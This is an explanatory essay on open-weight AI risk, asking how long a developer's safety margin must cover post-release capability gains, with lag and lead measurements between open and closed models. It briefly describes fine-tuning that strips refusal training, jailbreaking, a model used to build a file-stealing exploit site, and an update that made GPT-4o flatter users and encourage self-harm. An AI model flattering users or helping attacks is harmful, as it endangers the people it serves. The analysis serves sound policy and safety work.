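# Does an open-weight model's long-run improvement matter once newer open models surpass it?

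## What does releasing a model's weights commit a developer to?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Llama, from the American company Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many large developers test their models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Those tests measure only what the model can do at release. Other people can keep improving it for as long as copies exist, so the developer has to decide how much future improvement to account for, and over what period. People disagree about whether that period can end as soon as a newer open model is better.

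### What a release hands over

A language model is a network of simple connected units, and its weights, also called parameters, are numbers that each set the strength of one connection. Together they determine what the model produces for a given input. A developer arrives at them through training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model does better at its tasks. Training is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $191 million for the computing power alone behind Google's Gemini. But the finished weights are a set of files small enough to copy easily. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, fits on a USB stick.

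Anyone who has the files can run the model, change it and pass it on without asking the developer. Researchers can examine its inner workings, a clinic can keep patient records on its own machines, and speakers of a minority language can adapt the model to that language without paying for training from scratch. Most such releases are not "open source" in the usual sense, because the developer withholds the training code and data. Some developers also attach licence conditions, but these restrain only people who are willing to obey them or afraid of being sued.

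### Why nobody can take it back

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that releasing a model's weights has "no undo button". Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recall in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that in April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, updated GPT-4o, a closed model that ran only on servers the company controlled. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier one. Later that year, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and people were soon downloading them more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot withdraw that model in the same way. Hugging Face could delete its copy, which would put off casual users, but anyone determined enough could find the files elsewhere or might already have them.

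The developer also loses the ability to monitor how the model is used. People reach a closed model through the developer's interface, so the developer can check who they are, watch for suspicious requests and cut off an account. A downloaded model runs on someone else's machine and sends nothing back, which leaves the developer with only indirect evidence. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, suggest watching for abuse of similar closed models and inspecting the modified versions that people post publicly. They concede that neither fully makes up for the lost monitoring.

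A developer also can't ensure that safeguards stay in place after releasing the weights. Developers often surround a closed model with filters that block harmful requests and answers, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests builds the safeguard into the weights, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. If the developer later finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, users can ignore it, and those with bad intentions have good reason to keep the old one.

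The most durable protection seems to be filtering hazardous material out of the training data. A model that never learned this material is harder to misuse, but a user can still supply the missing information in a document and ask the model to work with it. The developer cannot revisit this choice after release, either.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward, which is a reason to go slowly. Z.AI followed that reasoning with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first had selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own interface, and released the weights last. A staged release gives a developer time for testing, but it doesn't shorten the commitment that begins when the weights go out.

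### How a released model gets better

A post-release gain is capability that other people add to a model after its release. There are four main sources:

- Fine-tuning is extra training on a small, carefully chosen set of examples, and it can sharply improve a model in one subject at a small fraction of the original cost.
- Further training is a larger effort of the same kind, in which a well-equipped team might use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers, to build up abilities the original developer never developed.
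- Tools let the model search for information, run code or operate other programs, which matters especially for hacking.
- Better prompting draws stronger answers from unchanged weights, for instance by telling the model to work through a problem in steps.

These gains differ from the removal of safeguards. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may still be able to explain it, and removing the refusals exposes that existing ability. A careful tester can find it before release by testing a version that does not refuse. It is much harder to test for an ability that someone adds two years later, using a method nobody had thought of at the time of release. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the term "capability overhang" for when later improvements take a model well beyond what its first safety evaluation showed.

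Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who don't change the weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional engineering teams, and actors with resources like those of an AI company. A professional team can make a difficult modification once and publish the result, called a derivative, for ordinary users to download and run. A model's potential should therefore be measured by what the most capable of these people could get out of it, including people the developer would never knowingly have served.

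### From a test score to a safety margin

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main ways developers estimate a model's dangerous capabilities. They give the model automated tests, such as questions on laboratory technique. They ask experts to probe it at length for harmful abilities, which is called red-teaming. They also run uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Many companies tie the results to capability thresholds they set in advance. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add protections, restrict access or hold the model back.

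A model that scores just under the threshold may still be dangerous, because tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." The same month, the American developer Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers therefore need a safety margin between the capability they measure and the threshold they mean to stay under. For an open-weight model, that margin has to cover later gains in capability as well as measurement error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case assessment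 of such models to include the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning.

How long a model stays below a danger threshold after release depends on how quickly outsiders improve it. Suppose human experts score 80 out of 100 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and a developer treats 80 as the threshold. Its new model scores 55, which leaves a margin of 25 points. The testers think they may have missed up to 10 points of ability, so they count on only 15. That margin lasts three years if outsiders add 5 points a year, but at most a month if somebody finds a fine-tuning method worth 15 points in the first month.

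In symbols, let C be the measured capability, e the largest likely error, T the threshold, and g(h) the most that outsiders could add within a time h after release. The developer needs

C + e + g(h) < T.

The horizon h is the length of time after release whose gains the margin is meant to cover. A developer that plans only for the next twelve months of improvements has a horizon of one year. Lengthening the horizon can only increase g(h), since a published technique stays published. A long horizon may therefore require the developer to release a weaker model, remove more of its dangerous knowledge, or keep the weights private.

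Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that developers who intend to release a model's weights should stay well below the level of human experts, for example at a threshold halfway to it. On the invented test, counting from zero, the limit would fall to 40 and the model with 55 points would fail. Tse and colleagues likewise hold that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Both recommendations concern the size of the margin and leave open how long it should last.

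That omission matters less for a closed model. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models repeat lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life, for instance after a set time or when more users gain access. They also keep monitoring the model once it is on the market. If a new technique makes the model more dangerous than expected, the developer can add filters, limit access or withdraw the model. A closed model's margin therefore only needs to last until the developer can act on the next evaluation. Theft of the weights would end this advantage, which is one reason companies guard them.

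The developer of an open-weight model can repeat its tests too, and has good reason to. If it finds, eighteen months after release, that outsiders have pushed the model over the threshold, it can warn people, ask hosting sites to remove the worst derivatives and set a stricter limit for its next model, but it can't change the copies already in circulation. Its margin has no natural end date, so the developer has to choose one in advance or decide that there is none.

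### The terms of the dispute

One possible end date is when the model is superseded, meaning that another open model is better at the same task for the same users. Suppose a small firm uses an open model to write software on its one graphics card. A new open model supersedes the old one for that firm if it runs on the same card and writes better software. A larger model that needs a rack of servers doesn't supersede the old one for that firm, however well it scores.

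Whether this moment should matter depends on whether one counts marginal or absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Bengio and colleagues cite early research on biological weapons in which people with internet access but no chatbot found weapons-related information about as often as people with a 2023 chatbot. By that measure, the chatbots added little risk. Absolute risk is the total risk at a given level of capability, whatever else is available. If three open models can already help a novice run a convincing email fraud, a fourth of equal skill adds little marginal risk, but its absolute risk is as high as the first model's was.

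The choice of baseline matters more now that open models have improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. A developer releasing weights may therefore be close to the capabilities that worry developers of closed models, and another open model may soon surpass its own.

On one view, the horizon can end when the model is superseded. If someone who wants to do harm can obtain a better open model for the same purpose, later improvements to the older one add no marginal risk, even if they carry it past the danger threshold. Supporters can draw on a premise that Tse and colleagues accept, that a model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats abilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. If better open models arrive every few months, a margin of months is enough, and a longer one would keep useful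 models from the public without improving safety.

Others argue that the horizon has to extend well past that date. People keep using old models after better ones appear because the old ones are familiar and cheap to run, and because others have already worked out how to modify them. A harmful derivative of an old model can therefore still give someone an ability they would not otherwise have had. Proponents of this view also distrust a baseline that rises with every release. Raman and colleagues call it "a slippery slope" to judge a new open-weight release by comparison with the previous one. On this view, the margin should cover the years in which people may still be using and modifying the model, whatever else has come out since.

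## Why might a newer open model make an older one's later gains irrelevant?

Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can choose the best one available. For example, a criminal who wants help breaking into company networks might use model O in January because it is the best open model for the job. In June, another developer releases S, which does the job better and runs on the same machine, so the criminal switches to it. In December, a hobbyist finds a way to make O much better at hacking, but it is still worse than S, so the criminal gains nothing. O's developer could therefore have ignored the December improvement when it chose a safety margin in January.

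### The best open model at any moment

The argument is easier to check in symbols. For each open model i, let c_i be its capability at release, r_i its release date, and g_i(t − r_i) the post-release gain that outsiders have added by time t. The most that a misuser can get out of any open model at time t is

M(t) = max over all open models i of [c_i + g_i(t − r_i)],

counting only models that are already out by then. M(t) is the open frontier with everyone's later improvements included. An older model's gains can raise it only while that model is the one at the top. If O stands at 105 and S at 112, six more points for O leave the frontier where it was.

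An old model that people keep improving could in principle retake the lead. Supporters of the argument can reply that most methods of improvement work on more than one model. A good set of prompts, a program that lets a model run code, or a collection of training examples developed for the older model, O, can also be applied to the newer one, S. If both gain a point a month, S stays ahead. Fine-tuned weights are harder to carry over because O's altered weights can't be transplanted into S, so a team would have to repeat the training on S and pay for it again. How much of a gain usually carries over is an empirical question, and the argument assumes that most of it does.

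### From scores to dates

Suppose a particular harm, such as a novice making a dangerous virus, becomes feasible once some open model reaches capability K. A release then matters to the extent that it brings forward the date when an open model first reaches K. Similarly, O's post-release gains matter to the extent that they make that date earlier than it would have been if O had stayed exactly as its developer released it.

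Suppose the older model, O, scores 100 at release and gains one point a month for 12 months. The newer model, S, arrives in month 5 with a score of 112 and, for simplicity, never improves. If causing the harm requires a score of K = 108, O would reach it in month 8, but S exceeds that score when it arrives in month 5, so O's gains never matter. If K = 104, O reaches it in month 4, and its gains bring the danger forward by one month. If K = 108 but S doesn't arrive until month 15, O still reaches 108 in month 8, and its gains bring the danger forward by seven months.

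| Capability the harm needs (K) | O reaches it in | Time brought forward if S arrives in month 5 | Time brought forward if S arrives in month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | month 4 | 1 month | 11 months |
| 108 | month 8 | none | 7 months |
| 112 | month 12 | none | 3 months |

These numbers affect the safety margin. Suppose O's developer treats 108 as its danger threshold and, for simplicity, that its tests are exact. The model passes if the developer uses a five-month horizon, over which it expects O to reach 105, but fails with a one-year horizon, over which it expects O to reach 112. Whether the shorter horizon is safe depends on when S comes out, which O's developer has to guess.

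The threshold version also shows how much sooner danger would arrive if a developer released a model that fails the margin test. With a threshold of 104 and S due in month 5, O fails the test by one point, but releasing it would bring the danger forward by one month. A developer who accepts the argument might still decide that the model's benefits justify this.

The supersession argument doesn't help a developer whose model is already past K on the day of release. If K were 98, releasing O would bring the danger forward by five months even if no one improved it. Hendrycks and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to release the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. The supersession argument doesn't contradict them, because it is about how much later improvement to allow for.

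### Harms still out of reach and harms within it

The date an open model first crosses a capability threshold is a sensible measure for capability-limited harms, which are those that available open models cannot yet help with enough, so a better model changes what is possible. Mass-casualty biological weapons are the usual example. Other harms are already possible with existing models. Downloadable image generators have for some time been good enough to make fake sexual images of real people. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 essay in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes the field as "well past" that red line.

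Even after open models have made a harm possible, further improvements may still increase it. The threshold version of the argument puts the marginal risk of those improvements at zero, because they can't bring forward the date when the harm first became possible. But somebody who makes fake images needs only a model that is good enough, so the amount of abuse now depends on how cheap and easy the tools are and how many people have them, rather than on how capable the best model is. A hobbyist who got an old image model to run on an ordinary phone might increase abuse a good deal without moving the open frontier. Supporters could rebuild their argument around cost and say that newer models will soon be cheaper and easier as well, but they'd have to show that separately.

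Hacking has been moving from the capability-limited group to the group within reach of open models. In April, Nathan Lambert was unsure in his newsletter, Interconnects, whether it would be a red line for open text models. By the autumn he thought that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had crossed the capability level that people had feared. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. He adds that finding such a flaw is only one of several steps in a real attack, since the attacker still has to get people to visit the site. Some parts of hacking may therefore be within reach of open models while others remain capability-limited, and the two need separate thresholds.

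### What a few months might cost

Estimating the harm done over a number of months requires a rate of harm. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that releasing the weights of such models would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. That figure is an average over possible outcomes. In most years few people or none would die, but in a rare year a great many would.

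Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year came mainly from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he said killed around 30 million people. He thought the models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase about three times as large, or the inclusion of some deadlier pandemics.

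If an older model's later gains bring this ability forward by four months, Greenblatt's rate of 100,000 expected deaths a year implies about 33,000 expected deaths (100,000 × 4/12). The seven months in the example above would imply about 58,000. These figures are illustrative, and Greenblatt does not calculate them. They assume that deaths begin at the full rate on the day a model crosses the threshold, though attackers would need time to find the model and learn to use it. They also attribute to O only the deaths expected in the months before S arrives. Someone counting absolute risk could attribute the full 100,000 to O for every year that people could use it this way.

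The rate is uncertain, as Greenblatt says, because it depends heavily on how many people are willing to attempt bioterrorism and at least slightly competent at it, and on whether a few well-publicised early attacks would inspire others. He expected the toll to rise as models improved, and he thought much stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this first level of capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap between closed and open models' hacking abilities as preparation time for defenders. If defences such as screening are improving quickly, the months that an early crossing adds are the ones in which people are least protected, which is a reason not to treat all months alike.

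Greenblatt thought releasing these models would probably do more good than harm. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and thought open models would reduce it, both by letting researchers outside the large companies study capable systems directly and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He wasn't sure enough to campaign for release, since it meant "a large tax in blood" in return for an uncertain benefit, and he advised people worried about takeover not to campaign against it either. He expected release to do more harm than good for models that could greatly speed up AI research, or that could copy themselves and keep running without human help.

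### Who has something else to turn to

A newer model takes away an older one's importance only for people who can get the newer one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works this out group by group. The model in that paper supposes that a developer withholds its weights, and that each group of would-be users then finds an adequate substitute at some random time, at a constant rate of λ per year. The substitute might be a stolen copy, a foreign release or something the group builds itself. If q is how useful the original model is to the group, then what releasing it still adds after t years is, on average,

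q · e^(−λt).

The second factor is the probability that the group would still lack a substitute. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95, which implies an average wait of a little over a year. At that rate, the release keeps about 39 percent of its original effect on them after one year and 6 percent after three. The same decay applies if q stands for a post-release gain and the substitute matches the improved model, so a gain that arrives in the third year would matter very little to such attackers.

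A newer open model could justify a short horizon even for casual attackers, for whom Commey sets λ close to zero because they usually have no other route. With λ that low, the release gives them nearly its full effect however late one looks. But they could download the newer model too, and Commey's model adds up the rates for separate routes. If a better open model arrived every six months on average and everybody could run it, λ would be at least 2 per year for every group, and only about 14 percent of the release's effect would remain after a year.

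Whether a newer open model makes an older one's later gains irrelevant depends largely on whether "everybody could run it". In April, Interconnects guessed that running a model as large as Claude Mythos, a closed model Anthropic had just announced, would take about a hundred high-end chips and cost about $10,000 a day. A newer open model of that size would be no use to a casual attacker with one graphics card, whose λ would stay near zero.

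Commey does not recommend release. The paper adds a separate penalty for release because nobody can recall the weights, and compares four policies, from tightly controlled access to release with minimal restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, release with default safeguards was best most often, in 43.6 percent of cases, but each policy's share changed a great deal when Commey widened or narrowed the input ranges.

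### What the marginal-risk framework leaves open

Supporters of open models were comparing them with substitutes before anyone worried about horizons. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess the marginal risk that open models add through deliberate misuse. The framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* has six steps:

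1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker works differently from a state agency.
2. Establish how much of this harm exists without open models. Criminals were sending personalised scam emails long before they had any.
3. Describe the defences already in place, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add something. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds nothing, whereas the ability to fine-tune an image model on a particular person creates a new risk.
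5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, perhaps with open models of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including any forecast of how capable models will become or how cheap to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and voice-cloning scams, and found the analysis incomplete for six of the seven. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish by itself that open models have increased the risk.

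The framework doesn't fix a date for the comparison. Steps 2 and 3 describe the world at the time of the analysis, which for a developer means the day of release. Step 5 brings in later changes because defences will change, and step 6 includes forecasts. Step 4 also allows "possibly hypothetical" baselines. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a closed release of the same model, but an analyst could also use an open model that doesn't exist yet. The framework is therefore compatible with the supersession argument but doesn't endorse it.

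After an open model is released, better open models come out and people improve the old one. A comparison made on release day misses both. Tse and colleagues make the point about later improvements when they write that such a comparison "does not settle" how much harm a release could cause later. Their example is DeepSeek's R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still jailbreak it. An analyst who counts next year's better models in a developer's favor should also count next year's improvements to the old model against the developer, as the formula for M(t) does.

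### Where the argument appears

The full argument, with its maximum and its dates, is a reconstruction. Defenders of open release state parts of it, usually while discussing other topics. Companies have also acted as if they accepted some of it.

Lambert comes closest to stating the threshold version of this argument. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos to only a few partners because of its hacking skills, and one podcast host said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. In the early autumn, Lambert wrote that if the weights had got out in April, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Releasing Mythos's weights in April would have put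 a model at that level in the open about five months earlier, and Lambert judged that the world could have coped with that.

By October 30, after a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, he still "largely" stood by the claim but said he had become nervous about it and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He was also judging with hindsight. A developer choosing a safety margin in April could not have known when GLM-5.3 would arrive or how good it would be.

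Others have used similar reasoning about closed models. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had caught up, which weakened the case for keeping one strong model away from attackers. A week later, Saxe (2026) argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers already had open models only a few months behind the closed ones, and could make them more useful for attacks than closed models by removing the safety training and fine-tuning them for hacking. Saxe wanted wider access to closed models and more open releases from American companies. His case relies on models that attackers already have and on gains made after release, since fine-tuning is what makes those models so useful to attackers.

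Some defences of openness don't depend on a newer model surpassing the older one. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) defended releasing the most capable models, arguing that even the best of them gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". If that were still true, the length of the time horizon would hardly matter, but Lambert's account of GLM-5.3 suggests that it is no longer true, at least for hacking.

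OpenAI reasoned this way when it released gpt-oss the same month. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks before releasing it, and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Zhang reports, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were already public and did about as well. The best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so a small gain might matter here.

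OpenAI compared its model with existing ones. The supersession argument extends that comparison to future models. It gained some support within weeks, when, according to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability. Neither company published comparable safety tests, however, and Transformer criticises OpenAI's approach for relying on "a moving target".

### What has to be true

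A margin of months is justified only if the next better open model arrives within months. Researchers can measure that interval separately, but people who discuss this often cite how far open models trail closed ones instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that lag at six months, and Interconnects puts it at 6 to 18 months, which it calls a "total blessing". A steady lag of six months is compatible with a new open leader every few weeks or only once a year.

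The newer model must also be able to replace the improved older one. Commey points out that a model can replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion. Some successors cost too much to run. Others may be worse at the task in question, for instance because their developers filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. O could then trail S on every public benchmark and still be the best open model for making a weapon. A general ranking of models can therefore mislead, so M(t) has to be worked out for each harm and each kind of user.

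Misusers also have to be willing to switch. Checking whether they still use old models can't settle this alone, because those using an improved old model might have switched if nobody had improved it. Suppose a gang uses an improved version of O a year after S came out. If the gang would have moved to S without the improvement, and S would have served it as well, the improvement made no difference to its victims. The improvement did make a difference if the gang would otherwise have given up or carried on with something weaker.

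The last premise is that the successor would have come anyway. Supporters of open models assume this in a slogan reported by Astral Codex Ten, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". If that is true, withholding a model can do damage. Commey considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Keeping the weights private then deprives defenders of a tool and takes nothing from the state, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough casual misuse or permanent harm to outweigh the loss to defenders.

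But S may depend on O's release, if its developer learned from O or felt free to publish because O was already out. S may also never be released. Astral Codex Ten predicts that governments will respond to the first serious attack using an open model by banning such models. An effective ban would stop S but leave existing copies of O in circulation. O could then remain the best open model for years, and all its later gains would matter.

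## How soon do newer open models overtake older ones?

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, almost ten months after closed models had reached the same level. V3 led the open models for only twenty-five days, until DeepSeek released R1, which was far better.

An open model's lead is the time it spends as the best open model. The horizon depends on this lead, but researchers have much more often measured the open-closed lag, which is the time from when a closed model first reaches a score to the release of an open model that matches it.

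### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones, using an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, which was 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. Among earlier flagships, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek's R1 was 130.

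By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag grows by a day each day until a new open leader arrives, and then it drops. Measuring the lag only on release days therefore gives a lower figure than averaging it over all days.

Epoch AI calculates such an average using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier Epoch AI calculation covering January 2023 to October 2025.

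Epoch AI's test for catching up is lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. The best open model averaged 8 points below the best closed one, and Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months (8/14 × 12 ≈ 6.9).

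It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. They find that in each new era, open models took about half as long as in the previous one to catch the closed model that began it. In the second era, DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to catch OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the third, Moonshot took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But three eras make a short trend, and the measured lag depends on which closed model is chosen. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it.

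For hacking, the most detailed measurement comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years of it, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight suited an expert with more than ten. At all four levels, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

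AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall because it can't sustain a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. From both tests together, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

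In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, by then the best open model for hacking, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's hacking index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. AISI's tasks are broader, so the two results don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

### Why the measurements disagree

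The same model can appear two or eight months behind, depending on who tests it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an online tracker, uses another Artificial Analysis index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, then released its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Measurement | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
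|---|---|---|
| Tracker, general ability | 2.2 months behind | 3.4 months behind |
| CAISI, general ability | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | no separate estimate | about 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train a model on questions similar to those in a public benchmark, and the benchmark questions themselves can end up in the training data. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44 and 60. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with closed models released about two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing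 the results, found it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

Epoch AI likewise warns that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, so lags based on public scores are probably too short. Poor hosting can make the lag look too long, because a badly configured copy of an open model scores below its real ability. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro on cloud machines it controlled and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published GPQA score.

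The method of combining tests matters as well. CAISI borrows one from school examinations. It gives each model i an ability θ_i and each question j a difficulty δ_j, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

p = σ(θ_i − δ_j),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The difficulties matter when models have taken different tests, because a model that solves half of a hard set then rates above one that solves half of an easy set. On its published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as good on any given task.

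Whether R1 had caught up when it came out depends on the choice of benchmarks. Raschka's 130 days run from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, to R1's release, so on that index R1 had caught up. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12 points short, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025.

All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public could use or testers could score. Companies often have better models that they have not released, so the figures understate the lag. This does not affect the lead, which depends only on open models.

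### How long an open model stays in front

Epoch AI published model scores and release dates with its May 2026 estimate. A model counts as a leader here if it scored higher than every open-weight model released before it. There are about 20 leaders, from Meta's first LLaMA to Kimi K2.6. The fourth column below counts the days until the next leader, and the last counts the days until some open model scored at least three points higher.

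| Open leader | Released | Score | Days until a higher score | Days until 3 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Feb 24, 2023 | 109.3 | 144 | 144 |
| Llama 2-70B | Jul 18, 2023 | 113.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stable Beluga 2 | Jul 20, 2023 | 116.4 | 105 | 272 |
| Yi-34B | Nov 2, 2023 | 117.4 | 39 | 167 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Dec 11, 2023 | 117.7 | 128 | 128 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Apr 17, 2024 | 121.2 | 1 | 20 |
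| Llama 3-70B | Apr 18, 2024 | 122.7 | 19 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 7, 2024 | 124.4 | 31 | 77 |
| Qwen2-72B | Jun 7, 2024 | 125.7 | 46 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 23, 2024 | 129.1 | 58 | 156 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 19, 2024 | 129.4 | 84 | 98 |
| Phi-4 | Dec 12, 2024 | 131.2 | 14 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 26, 2024 | 133.1 | 25 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 20, 2025 | 139.9 | 128 | 186 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | May 28, 2025 | 142.2 | 58 | 58 |
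| Qwen3-235B (July) | Jul 25, 2025 | 145.8 | 129 | 256 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 1, 2025 | 146.5 | 57 | 127 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 27, 2026 | 148.2 | 70 | 83 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 7, 2026 | 149.9 | 13 | not by late May |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 20, 2026 | 151.6 | not by late May | not by late May |

The 19 completed leads lasted 1, 2, 13, 14, 19, 25, 31, 39, 46, 57, 58, 58, 70, 84, 105, 128, 128, 129 and 144 days. The median is 57 days, and the longest is a little under five months. Leads are not obviously getting shorter, since the six that began with R1 or later have a median of 64 days.

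Nearly half the leads lasted longer than the median, so it is a poor guide for anyone who wants a margin to last until the next leader arrives. Five of the 19 leads lasted more than 100 days. A two-month plan would have been too short for seven of them, while a five-month plan would have covered all 19.

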